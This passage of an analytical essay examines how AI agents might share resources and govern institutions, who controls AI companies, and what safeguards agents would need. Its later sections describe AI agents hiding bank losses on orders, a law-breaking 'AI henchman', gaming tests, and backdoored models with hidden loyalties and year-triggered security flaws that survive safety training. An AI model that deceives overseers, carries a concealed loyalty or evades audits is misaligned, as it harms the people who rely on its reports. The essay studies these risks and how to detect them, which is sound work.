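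People with 25 tokens each did even worse than that until they could talk. The table gives their average gain as a percentage of the best possible gain. In some versions, players could pay a fee to fine someone else, and the last column subtracts those fees and fines.

| What players could do | Gain | Gain after fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 21% | 21% |
| Fine, but not talk | 37% | 9% |
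| Talk once | 55% | 55% |
| Talk before every round | 73% | 73% |
| Talk once, with fines imposed by the researchers | 85% | 67% |
| Talk, then vote to have fines | 93% | 90% |

The groups that voted for fines broke their agreements only 4 percent of the time. They had chosen to have fines, so they may have been more cooperative to begin with. Still, they contrast sharply with the groups in the second row, who could fine but not talk, and who spent so much on punishing one another that they ended up poorer than with no fines at all.

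Another researcher, Robert Moir, tested whether talking helped simply because it let players work out the best total. He told players the answer, and their behaviour changed for only one round. They needed an agreement, evidence that others were keeping it, and a chance to scold those who weren't. This matters for the canal because calculating the best use of water is the part of the farmers' job that AI can most easily do.

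### When the players are AI agents

Early AI agents were poor at sharing resources. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which AI agents share a renewable resource such as a fishery. Even the best model kept the resource from collapsing in fewer than 54 percent of runs.

Hugo Dante repeated Ostrom's experiments with AI agents in 2025. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026), a proposal for governing agents with different owners, reports that Dante's agents reached full efficiency when they could both make agreements and punish violations, but failed when they could only talk. If so, they differ greatly from people, for whom talk alone raised the gain from 21 to 73 percent.

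The finding needs some caution because the failure of talk may be confined to some versions of Dante's experiment. His dissertation, *Behavior in Silico*, reports reproducing the central results of *Covenants With and Without a Sword*, the 1992 study by Ostrom, Walker and Gardner. Ruan and Zhang's account of the human results also differs from Ostrom's. They give 37 percent as the efficiency without communication, but in her chapter 37 percent is the efficiency of groups that could fine but not talk.

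Other experiments suggest that the kind of punishment matters. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) used a game in which four players decide how much to contribute to a common pot over ten rounds. When players could pay to punish one another, people's contributions in the final round rose by about twelve tokens, while AI agents' contributions fell slightly, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. The agents also made little use of earlier rounds, whereas people who meet repeatedly remember how others treated them. Being punished in one round had almost no link to whether an agent punished others in the next.

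Punishment worked much better when a vote triggered it and the software carried it out. In *Restitution Over Deterrence*, a single greedy outsider emptied a simulated fishery within two or three rounds despite social pressure. Letting a majority vote immediately return the outsider's catch to the water improved results by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four families of models. Expelling the outsider or returning the fish later was less effective. On the canal, a vote could immediately send water back to the farmers who had lost it, without relying on any agent's willingness to confront a neighbour.

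Cooperation also depends on which model the agents run on. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), agents without a manager or any way to communicate cooperated 100 percent of the time on Claude, 64 percent on DeepSeek, 16 percent on Grok and never on Qwen. A farmer who bought a cheap delegate might unknowingly affect how well her canal's users cooperate. More capable models did not always cooperate more. *Corrupted by Reasoning* let agents choose between groups with and without sanctions. As *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) summarises the results, ordinary models contributed 69 to 94 percent of what they could, while models trained to reason at length contributed only 27 to 63 percent. These were 2025 models, but *CoopEval* also found that more recent ones consistently acted in their own interest when they expected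 to play only once.

### One agent with more power

All these agents had equal rights over the resource. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) tested what happens when one agent has more power than the rest. Four agents shared a pool worth $120, and whatever they left in it doubled after each round, up to the original $120, so together they could take $60 a round indefinitely. In the equal version, all four chose how much to take at the same time. In another, a "boss" chose last, after seeing what the others had taken. In a third, a "king" also chose last and could take everything that was left. In the final version, the king also told the others how much was in the pool and could lie about it.

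Borah's main results cover six models, each run five times in each version. On average, the pool lasted all 12 rounds in 90 percent of runs among equals, 47 percent with a boss, 23 percent with a king and 13 percent with a king who could lie. In GPT-5's runs, the pool never collapsed among equals or with a boss, but always collapsed with a king. GPT-4o was the only model whose pool lasted in every run with a king who could not lie.

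The same model played every role in a run, so the collapses came from how power was arranged and not from a selfish type of agent. A system that collected every farmer's request and then opened the canal's gates would hold much the same position as the king. If it also ran the flow meters, the farmers' agents could not independently check what it told them. Capping what any gate releases and letting the farmers keep their own meter could prevent this.

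### Letting agents write the rules

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) went further and let agents make binding laws. Five agents shared a fishery for up to 12 rounds. Each had to obtain seven fish a round, could use savings to cover a shortfall, and starved if it still didn't have enough. After each harvest, the agents could propose laws written as short computer programs. Software tested each proposal and previewed its effects for the agents, who could then pass it by majority vote.

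When there were enough fish for everyone, groups that could make laws avoided both collapse and starvation in 75 percent of runs, against 52.5 percent for groups that could not, though the difference could be chance given the six comparisons Rehm made. In the hardest version, the five agents needed 35 fish a round, but the fishery shrank until it could yield only 28, exactly enough for four. Law-making groups succeeded in 2.5 percent of those runs. They often proposed expelling an agent but almost always voted it down. Giving one agent the power to pass laws alone raised the success rate to 15 percent, and starting with 100 units of common savings raised it to 27.5 percent. Letting the agents reason at length also raised it to 27.5 percent, so reasoning may help agents more when they can pass binding laws than when each only decides how much to contribute.

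The votes depended heavily on how the ballot presented the question. Rehm tested a law that expelled a member, varying only when it took effect. The law passed 8 percent of the time when the removal was immediate and the preview named the agent to be removed, and 55 percent when the removal came in a later round and the preview named no one. Two thirds of voters mentioned the removal when explaining their votes, so most understood the law. When no one was named, agents approved their own future removal about as often as another agent's. Adding a sentence to the instructions could matter even more. In the hardest conditions, agents accepted their own removal 91 percent of the time when reminded of their duty to the community and 2.5 percent when told to look after themselves.

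Rehm's agents voted on their own survival, so delegates voting on a farmer's water might behave differently. But if they behaved the same way, a farmer's delegate could approve a rule that cut off her water in the next drought, as long as the ballot did not mention her. Whoever wrote the delegates' instructions and the ballots would have a lot of power over the canal without owning any of it.

### AgentCity

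Ruan and Zhang designed AgentCity for agents that belong to different people, so no single owner can set the rules for all of them. Agents write the operating rules as smart contracts, which are programs that run on a public blockchain. Ordinary software carries out the rules, and humans settle disputes. Anyone who can read code can read the rules, even if the reasoning of the agents that help to write them is impossible to follow.

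If the canal used this system, an agent proposing a change to the water turns would need at least five sponsors. Another agent would publish figures on how the current rules had performed. The agents would then debate for up to three rounds and rank all the options. The result would count only if 60 percent of them voted. Software would check the winning option against a constitution that only humans can change. Every agent would have a registered human owner, who would pay a deposit and lose some of it if the agent misbehaved. A panel of people could freeze any agent.

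This leaves final authority with people, but not necessarily with the users. The founders provide the constitution and the money, and set the goals. Agents cannot change the voting procedure or the way the system scores their work. Each agent also gets an equal vote, regardless of how many agents its owner has. If a rich farmer could register ten agents by paying ten deposits, she would have ten votes, and the canal would start to resemble a company. A limit of one voting agent per farmer would prevent this, but only if each agent's owner could be identified.

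AgentCity does not yet show whether agents would govern well under this constitution. Ruan and Zhang planned to run 200 agents for 200 rounds under four sets of rules, ranging from no governance to the full system. Halfway through, they would add 15 hostile agents, five of them voting as a bloc, and remove 20 of the most trusted agents. Their paper reports only that pilots with five agents showed the test was feasible, and Rehm noted in September 2026 that the paper contained no completed evaluation. Even a good result would leave the human judges untested, because a program with fixed rules would take their place.

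### Votes that follow tokens

Decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) already combine code with voting by members. A DAO whose tokens belong to the people who use its service resembles a commons. But holders can usually sell their tokens, and those with more tokens usually get more votes, as with shares in a company. The DAO may therefore come to serve investors who never use its service.

Low turnout makes concentrated ownership more powerful. If only 10 percent of all tokens vote, a holder with slightly more than 5 percent can decide the result alone. If every token voted, the same holder would need allies with another 45 percent. AI delegates could reduce this problem by voting on proposals that members find too boring to read. But they would not limit a holder who already had more than half of all tokens. And if most members used delegates that ran on one model, high turnout could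 hide the fact that a single model was deciding how most of them voted.

Flawless code would not determine who is in control either. *Digest 25* from nsnodes describes a July 2026 study that examined 48 DAOs for attacks that work even if the software has no bugs. The study traced who can put a proposal to a vote, delay it, certify it and carry it out. Someone who controls one of these steps may be able to block a majority without breaking a rule.

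Schneider had long assumed that online communities need fixed software to escape "implicit feudalism", his term for the unaccountable power of whoever runs a platform or group chat. In *Constitutional agents for online governance*, he reluctantly reconsiders because of the progress of AI agents. An agent that applied a written constitution could handle cases no programmer had foreseen, but members would have to trust its reading of the text.

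### A third form, or a set of techniques?

The commons may seem less distinctive if firms also adopt Ostrom's rules. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, recommends them for companies whose people and AI agents might pursue narrow goals that harm the company. He borrows an equation from evolutionary biology that splits the change in a firm's average performance into selection between groups and selection within them. Suppose a lender's agents work in teams, and some do well by hiding useful information from colleagues. Hiding will spread if the lender copies whichever individual agents score highest, but sharing may spread if it expands the teams that perform best together. In Harré's framework, monitoring and graduated penalties help by making cooperation benefit each agent.

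*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) takes convergence further by proposing the same division of powers at every scale, from a single organisation to an internet-wide society of agents.

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, instead treats the commons as a third form of governance beside the market and the state. His examples include data cooperatives, publicly funded computing centres and language models that volunteers build together. In his view, a commons differs most sharply from the other two in collective choice, meaning that most people affected by the rules can help change them. A firm's owners set its rules, and a regulator's rules come from statute.

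The two views conflict less than they seem to. Harré's lender could adopt Ostrom's monitoring, penalties and dispute procedures while keeping the same members and leaving every vote with its shareholders. To become a commons, it would also have to let its borrowers change the rules, which those techniques don't require.

But Garrido-Merchán's category already includes arrangements in which users do little. In a data trust, for example, people give control of their data to a trustee who must act in their interests. If that counts as a commons, a canal run by loyal AI delegates might count too. Collective choice would then have to mean that users can change the rules, whether or not they regularly do.

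### When users are represented but absent

None of these simulations had human users whose living depended on the resource. The closest evidence on delegation comes from an experiment by Francisco Santos, Tom Lenaerts and colleagues, cited in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026). They found that delegating to artificial agents encouraged prosocial behaviour in a game where a group faces a shared risk. This may be because people who give instructions in advance are less tempted to cheat later. But the game was short, while people who share a canal may have to maintain it for decades.

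Agents can measure water, and they can enforce a rule well when a vote has immediate effect and the software returns what someone took. The evidence for letting them make the rules is much weaker, because their votes changed so much with the wording of a ballot or an instruction. Nobody has shown that agreements between agents create trust between the people they represent. A farmer who reads that all 50 agents complied learns mostly about the software, and less about her neighbour than if she had seen the neighbour close a gate on time.

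Törbel's commons survived even though its cattle owners delegated much of the work, but they kept the yearly meeting that sets policy. The farmers could similarly let agents run the canal day to day but vote themselves on how to share water in a drought, whom to admit and which system to use. Before each vote, every farmer would need to see how the proposal could affect her, including in later years.

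If the farmers gave up the meetings too, they might still have the formal right to overrule their agents. But Ostrom says that experience of organising helps people govern a resource, and a generation that had never settled a dispute over water would have little of it. If the supplier then doubled its price or the agents started to favour the largest farm, the farmers would have to rebuild an institution before they could use their rights.

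## Could a company rule like a state, or a state be run like a company?

The company that supplies the farmers' AI agents might also supply agents to the lender and the finance ministry. If it changed what its model would do, the agents at all three would follow a rule that none of the three had made. A company in that position has some public power without holding public office. Some writers want governments to become more like companies, owned by investors and run by managers for profit. And if most income came from capital instead of wages, citizens might live as shareholders do.

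### Private rules with public effects

AI developers decide which requests their models refuse, and they close the accounts of users who break their rules. Legally, these rules are contract terms, which customers can avoid by going elsewhere. The terms have more effect once a model does an institution's work, because leaving becomes harder. A lender that has dismissed its loan officers, for example, can't easily keep operating while it looks for another supplier.

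*Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law, argues that AI is shifting economic and, increasingly, political power from governments to companies. It notes that by 2022, industry was releasing nearly all the significant AI models that Stanford's AI Index tracked. The essay compares today's technology companies to the East India Company but says they lack its military power.

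A dispute in February 2026 showed both the power an AI supplier can have over a government and the limits of that power. Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The government told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Many people would welcome those restrictions on the government's use of AI, but no voter chose them, and another supplier might have set none. The government could change suppliers and punish the company, whose main recourse was the state's own courts.

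### Who controls Anthropic?

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. Its 26 October filing described a structure that gives public investors very little control. The Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints and removes four of the company's seven directors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*). The trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. It cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, so it would have to act through the directors it elects.

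Anthropic's seven founders control most other votes through a single share, which carries 50.1 percent of the voting power on general shareholder matters, including the choice of the other three directors. The share keeps that percentage even if Anthropic issues more stock, Libnanews' *Anthropic* reports. The founders normally decide how to use it by majority, with one vote each. After the listing, each founder owns about 3.2 percent of the class of stock sold to the public, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Four founders who together own about 13 percent of that stock can therefore outvote all other shareholders combined.

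Elon Musk has a claim to about 42 percent of SpaceX's cash flows but more than 80 percent of its votes, according to *The Governance of Dual Class Firms* (2026). This lets him make decisions alone at SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Anthropic's structure at least requires several people to agree.

If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, the company will take back the founders' special share 450 days later, without paying for it. Ordinary shareholders will then elect the other three directors, while the trust keeps its majority. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), the directors will also serve staggered three-year terms, an arrangement that companies once used to slow hostile takeovers.

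Until then, the founders may have more power than the trust. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Employees have a special class of shares for certain votes, and how many each employee holds depends almost entirely on how much stock they have pledged to charity.

That leaves open who can stop the release of a dangerous model. Sharma (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that, under Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" normally decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. The board and the trust must both approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' AI already poses similar risks. Directors will hesitate to use a veto that would bankrupt the company. Sharma suggests testing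 such safeguards financially by asking what would happen to the company's cash and customers if it delayed a launch by 90 days.

### Does anyone outside have a say?

Someone whose loan application Claude scored has no formal role in Anthropic's governance. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against a public mission and the interests of people its conduct affects. But under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over that balance, and the directors owe no duty to the other people whose interests they weigh.

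Even shareholders would find it hard to enforce the trust agreement. Sharma reports that an investor or group must hold at least 10 percent of the relevant votes for a year before suing, and keep that stake until the case ends. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that The Standard mentioned before the listing, this could mean owning about $100 billion of stock. The trustees, the company and the founders have separate rights to enforce the agreement, but they are all insiders.

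The trustees are independent of the company's profits, but that doesn't make them answerable to the public. The founders helped choose the first trustees, and sitting trustees elect their successors, according to Anthropic's 2023 description of the trust. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the design is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

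OpenAI has a stronger link to a public official. Since October 2025 its business has been a public benefit corporation under a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, which owns 26 percent of it and can appoint and remove every director. An agreement with California's attorney general confirms that power. It also lets the Foundation's safety committee halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. Californians elect their attorney general, so voters have indirect influence over whether OpenAI keeps these promises, though not over which models it releases.

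OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates usually decides whether a model is safe enough. Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that with this overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has tried to limit the problem by keeping the chair of the safety committee, Zico Kolter, off the company's board.

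Formal powers like these have failed before. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, as it was entitled to do. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and four days later Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not a dispute about safety. According to Fortune (2026), Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School count in a paper only three companies that have ever given guardians of a mission power over investors: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Fortune calls the Ben & Jerry's arrangement a spectacular failure. Three cases are too few to show that such guardians always lose, but they give little reason for confidence in them.

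Automation could change who wins the next conflict between a board and its chief executive. In 2023, OpenAI's board gave way partly because the company was worth little without its staff. Claude already writes more than 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's code, according to The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026). A board with AI engineers could dismiss a chief executive without worrying about losing staff, as long as the agents took instructions from the board. If they took instructions from the chief executive, he could ignore both the board and the remaining employees.

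The Korea Times argues for securities rules that would require outside audits of AI companies' safety controls, modelled on a 2002 American law that made companies check their financial controls. This would give people outside the company a reason to inspect it. But securities law protects investors, so an audit might overlook harm to borrowers or voters that didn't threaten the share price. Most people still rely on the state to restrain AI companies.

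### Government as a joint-stock company

Curtis Yarvin, an American software developer who blogged as Mencius Moldbug, proposed replacing states with companies. In *Patchwork*, a series of essays from 2008, he imagined a world of thousands of small territories, each owned by a company. Shareholders would choose the management, and residents would be customers, with the right to leave but not to vote. He called the system "neocameralism", after the administration of eighteenth-century Prussia.

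His argument can be put in five steps:

1. A government that nobody owns has no one who gains from running it well in the long term.
2. A company that owned a territory would profit from making people want to live and work there.
3. Its share price would reflect income far into the future, so bad decisions would cost the owners immediately.
4. The owners could dismiss a bad manager without a revolution.
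5. Residents who were still unhappy could move to a competitor.

The third step is the strongest part of the case. Suppose harsh policing drives enough people out of a company's city to permanently cut its income by $100 million a year. If investors value each dollar of lasting yearly income at $20, the company's shares lose $2 billion in value as soon as investors notice. A politician who expects to leave office in three years has no similar stake in the city's long-term income. Share prices would discipline the government of Yarvin's city as they discipline Jensen and Meckling's founder.

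The city relies on residents' ability to leave, but that protects only people whom another territory wants. Suppose a resident pays the city $8,000 a year and costs it $5,000 in services. Any territory would want her, so her threat to leave gives the city a reason to treat her well. If AI then takes over her work and her payments fall to $2,000, she costs whoever hosts her $3,000 a year. Her city would save money if she left, and no competitor would have a reason to admit her. If most people were in her position, competition between territories would protect only those who owned assets.

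Yarvin noticed this problem in 2008, when it seemed to affect only a minority. He suggested permanent solitary confinement with virtual reality for residents who could not support themselves, presenting this as a humane alternative to killing them. His premises do not rule this out, because residents matter to the owners only as a source of income. Democracies can treat people terribly too, but those people can normally vote.

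Another objection is that residents would have unequal influence. A resident could buy shares, but only as many as she could afford, and the largest shareholder might live on another continent. Yarvin would reply that customers of a good restaurant do not need to elect the chef. But the city, unlike a restaurant, could decide how to punish people who leave without paying.

An ordinary company relies on the state's courts and police to make its manager obey the shareholders, but a company that owned its territory would have no state above it. Yarvin proposed locking the army's weapons with codes controlled by the shareholders' representatives, so that troops loyal to a rebellious manager could not fire. Robot soldiers would make this more practical than it was in 2008. But the locks would protect only whoever controlled the codes. Holders of 51 percent of the shares could use the codes to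 cancel the other 49 percent. A Delaware judge would forbid this in an ordinary company, whose shareholders depend on the state to guarantee their rights.

### Próspera

Charter cities, which the economist Paul Romer proposed in 2009, are a more modest idea. Poor countries would set aside empty land for new cities with better rules, which a foreign government might guarantee. People would move there only if they preferred those rules, and a country could try out reforms without imposing them on everyone. Shenzhen, which China opened to foreign business in 1980, is the usual example of how much a zone with separate rules can achieve.

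Próspera, on the Honduran island of Roatán, is the best-known attempt by a private company to govern like a state. A 2013 Honduran law allowed zones with their own taxes, regulations and civil courts, while national criminal law still applied. Residents sign an agreement with the zone, and businesses can choose which country's regulations to follow or propose their own. Próspera's charter provides for a nine-member council, five elected and four appointed by the company. Decisions need a two-thirds majority, so the elected members cannot pass anything without the vote of at least one company appointee.

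Consent is the best argument for Próspera, because its first residents chose to sign. But the argument does not cover children who grow up there, or neighbours in the village of Crawfish Rock who feared losing their land. Hondurans also did not clearly agree to give up part of their law. Their Supreme Court rejected an earlier version of the scheme in 2012, and Congress dismissed four of the judges before passing the new one.

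Honduras's Congress repealed the law in 2022, and in 2024 its Supreme Court declared the zones unconstitutional. Próspera kept operating, arguing that investment treaties would protect it for decades. The company behind it has claimed about $10.7 billion from Honduras before an international tribunal, roughly a third of the country's annual output. Próspera's power against Honduras comes from treaties between states, not from an army. The company still has considerable influence over voters, who may have to pay a great deal to change a law that an earlier government made.

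### Dubai

Samuel Hammond, who expects many government functions to move to private suppliers, has suggested that future states may resemble Dubai. Dubai is an attractive example because so many people choose to move there. Foreigners make up about nine tenths of the population, drawn by jobs, safety, quick administration and no personal income tax. The government owns large businesses, and a financial district has its own English-language commercial courts. Most residents deal with the state much as customers deal with a firm, paying for a permit and leaving if the terms no longer suit them.

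Dubai has customers, as a company does, but it has no shareholders who could sell control of it or vote out its ruler. The Al Maktoum family rules it by inheritance. Dubai is also not fully independent, because it belongs to the United Arab Emirates, and its richer neighbour Abu Dhabi gave it $10 billion of support during the 2009 debt crisis.

A banker with savings and a second passport can leave easily, but a construction worker in debt to the agent who recruited him may find it much harder, and his right to stay usually depends on his job. Foreigners seldom become citizens, however long they live there. The state can deport a resident who complains, a threat no ordinary firm can make to its customers.

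Dubai treats many newcomers well partly because it needs their work. If AI agents and robots did that work, the emirate could compete for wealthy people and manage without the rest. The Emirates are automating quickly. In 2025 the federal government set up an office to draft and review laws with AI. This changes how the government prepares laws, but not how much say residents have in them.

### Citizens who live on capital

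If AI reduced wages, governments could give everyone a share of the income from capital. Alaska has done this on a small scale since 1982. Its constitution requires at least a quarter of mineral royalties to go to the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the money and cannot spend the principal. Residents receive part of the earnings as a yearly dividend, which was $1,000 in the first year, $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with similar states and found no fall in overall employment, though more people worked part-time.

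A resident's claim on the Alaska Permanent Fund is unlike a share in a company. She cannot sell it, she loses it if she moves away, and a newcomer gets the same amount after a full calendar year of residence. The state first planned to pay people $50 for each year they had lived there, but the US Supreme Court struck that down in 1982 as unequal treatment. The amount also depends on politics. In 2016 the governor halved the dividend to help close a budget deficit, and the state's highest court ruled that he could. Residents who wanted the money back had to persuade legislators, and their votes gave them a way to do that.

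In 2021, Sam Altman proposed a yearly tax on large American companies of 2.5 percent of their value, paid in shares to a fund for all adults. Anthropic's policy ideas of October 2025 included national wealth funds with stakes in AI. OpenAI called for a public wealth fund in *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). A 2025 US law instead created individual accounts, which opened for contributions in July 2026. The government puts in $1,000 for each American child born from 2025 to 2028, and the money stays in stock-market index funds until the child turns 18. The fund managers normally vote the shares, so the children get capital but no say in how the companies are run.

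These sums are far too small to live on. Paying $20,000 a year to 260 million American adults would cost $5.2 trillion. To pay for this, a fund that could safely spend 4 percent of its value each year would need $130 trillion, which is most of what American households owned in late 2025. AI might create enough wealth to make such a fund possible, but a government would still have to acquire a large part of that wealth.

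The OpenAI Foundation already holds AI wealth for a public purpose. Its interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, or about $20 for each person alive, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The Foundation gave away $41 million that year, or half a cent per person, and planned to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, as Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports. Its mission is to benefit humanity, but the public cannot demand a payment from it or replace its directors.

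### Equal shares and equal votes

Ownership would not stay equal just because everyone started with an equal share. Suppose a town has 1,000 adults, each with one vote in town elections and one share in the company that owns the town's robots. Each share pays $10,000 a year. Over time, 500 people sell their shares to one neighbour for $100,000 each because of debts, illness or bad luck. She now holds 501 shares and can elect the whole board, which can stop paying dividends or hire her as chief executive.

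A resident who holds 501 of a company's 1,000 votes can outvote all the other shareholders. In town elections she still has one vote, and the other 999 residents can outvote her. They could tax the company and pay everyone an income again, including those who sold her their shares. If town votes had also been for sale, she might have bought a majority of them, and the sellers could not have voted to restore their income.

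Russia tried something similar in 1992, when it gave nearly every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold their vouchers cheaply because they needed money, and control of the firms passed to managers and investment funds.

Control of a company can become concentrated without anyone selling shares. If the holders of most of a company's voting shares let the same fund manager vote for them, the manager chooses the board. Citizens can follow a party's advice, but they cast secret ballots, so someone who tries to buy a vote cannot check how the seller voted. This protection would weaken if people let AI agents vote for them and the agents kept records that a buyer could inspect. Automation could then make votes easier to buy and sell, as shares are, without anyone intending it.

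Shares are closer to citizenship than to investment when they are equal, cannot be sold, and are available to each new generation. Congress applied some of these rules to the corporations it created for Alaska Natives in 1971. Each person enrolled received 100 shares and could not sell them, and the ban continues unless a corporation's shareholders vote to lift it. People born later had no automatic right to shares. Some had to wait for an inheritance or a gift, while some corporations voted to issue new shares to the young.

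### What would have to change

To become a state, a company would have to make rules that bind people in a territory whether or not they had agreed to them, and enforce those rules itself with no government able to overrule it. AI could do the enforcing, but the existing state could still overrule the company unless it was too weak or too dependent on the company to respond. Even then, the company's members would still be its shareholders. To become a democratic state, it would have to give equal votes to everyone it governed, and having more or better AI staff would not bring that about.

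A state would become a firm if people could buy and sell political votes, if those with more votes had more influence, and if citizens lost the right to remain when they stopped paying their way. Each of these would require a change to the law or the constitution, and AI agents could run every office in the finance ministry without any such change. But a state run by AI agents would have less need to keep its citizens content. A government that already treats most residents as customers, as Dubai's does, would have the least to change to become a firm.

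## Which safety mechanisms would each kind of governance need?

Suppose the lender's assets are worth $60 million more than its debts, and a recession causes $80 million of losses on its loans. Honest accounts would show that the lender is insolvent, and the finance ministry would have to close it or make its owners put in more money. Instead, someone tells the AI agents to hide the losses. The lender's agents offer struggling borrowers new loans just large enough to cover their missed payments, so every account looks up to date. The ministry's agents, which run on the same model, check the accounts and approve them.

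The order might have come from the lender's controlling owner, the finance minister, or someone unknown to both. Safety mechanisms can act on the agents, the organisation they work in, or the people who control it, but few mechanisms work against all three possible sources of the order.

### Why the usual tools may fail

Employers keep human staff honest by paying them for good work, watching what they do and punishing misconduct. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) doubts that these methods will work well on AI agents, which act at unprecedented speed and scale and make decisions that people cannot interpret.

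All three methods are hard to apply at the lender. An accountant may lose a bonus for false accounts, but an AI agent has no pay to lose. Its developer can reward accuracy during training, but only where the developer can tell what is accurate. Monitoring takes too long. If the agents change 40,000 loans in one night, an official who spends five minutes on each will need almost two years of full-time work to review them. Rohde (2026), in *Delegation Without Living Governance*, similarly argues that both advance rules and later audits lag behind decisions made at machine speed. Punishment is difficult too, because nobody can send an agent to prison, and switching one off leaves its copies running.

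Kolt borrows an example from the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman in which a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction does not specify which methods are off limits, when the agent should ask for permission, or whether it may pass work to other agents. A human employee would fill some of these gaps out of common sense or fear of the consequences. Kolt concludes that agents need new technical and legal infrastructure, partly to make their activities visible and to settle who is liable for them.

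### Agents that refuse illegal orders

Since AI agents lack the fear of punishment, one safeguard is to build them to obey the law anyway. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) contrasts two kinds of loyal agent. An "AI henchman" breaks the law whenever it expects this to benefit the person it works for. It may still behave well most of the time to avoid getting caught, just as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit. A law-following agent also works for its owner or operator, but it refuses illegal orders and will not use illegal means to carry out legal ones, even if nobody would find out.

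O'Keefe and colleagues think that because AI models can read statutes and court rulings in ordinary language, it is no longer necessary to translate particular laws into computer code, the approach earlier scholars imagined. An agent could look up the law, reason about it and consult a lawyer in hard cases. They would not require an agent to follow every law perfectly, and would let it take some legal risks. They care most about criminal law, constitutional law and the basic rules against injuring other people. An agent would have legal duties but would not need to become a legal person. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) points out that the proposal rests on ordinary agency law, under which a human agent already has no duty to obey an unlawful instruction.

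O'Keefe and colleagues would require an agent to pass a test of its law-following before it starts sensitive government work. They compare this with rules that generally keep people with serious criminal convictions out of the FBI and the armed forces. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, stress that the test should include cases in which someone tells the agent to break the law. As a backup, courts could cancel contracts that an AI henchman had tricked someone into signing, or set aside its official decisions. The government's own agents could also refuse to deal with agents without a certificate.

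Tests only show how an agent behaves while it is being tested. A developer can also train a model on the test questions, deliberately or by accident, which raises its score without making it more law-abiding. Even a perfectly lawful agent can do harm that legislators never considered. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that some actions are harmless when people take them but damaging at the speed and scale of AI. For example, many agents might learn to get around the rules that stop people from manipulating financial markets. The paper also notes that concepts such as intent are hard to apply to AI. Delaware's draft would address this by having courts presume what an agent knew and intended.

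### Audits for hidden loyalties

A loyalty audit looks for signs that an agent secretly serves someone else, which it might do even if it follows the law in every test. Auditors first record a digital fingerprint of the model, so that nobody can swap in a different version unnoticed after the audit. They then check who could have altered the training data, and compare how the model treats cases that differ only in who would benefit. For example, they might give the ministry's agents the same set of accounts twice, once under the lender's name and once under an invented one. If the agents approve only the first, the auditors need to find out why. They can also examine the model's internal workings for signs of a hidden aim.

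The main difficulty is that a hidden loyalty may appear only in rare circumstances. Suppose it affects one case in 10,000. The chance that an auditor sees it in 1,000 randomly chosen tests is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095, or about 10 percent

The auditor would need about 30,000 tests for a 95 percent chance of detecting the loyalty. Someone who planted it could also choose a trigger that the tests were unlikely to contain. In an experiment that Anthropic published in 2024, researchers trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour.

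Auditors do better if they can see more than a model's answers. In 2025 Anthropic gave four teams a model it had trained to pursue a concealed objective. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send it questions, did not. The model is now old, and a concealed objective in an experiment may be easier to find than one planted by a capable enemy. But the result suggests that a ministry should not buy agents from a supplier that refuses to show auditors how it trained them.

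Who should appoint the auditors also depends on the kind of governance. In a company, the owner can normally hire them, since the owner would be one of the victims of a hidden loyalty. A minister should not be able to choose the auditors for the ministry's agents, because the agents might be secretly loyal to the minister. The farmers who share a canal would have good reason to look for hidden loyalties but probably couldn't afford an audit, so farmers on several canals might have to share one or ask a public body to do it.

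### Tying each act to an agent and a person

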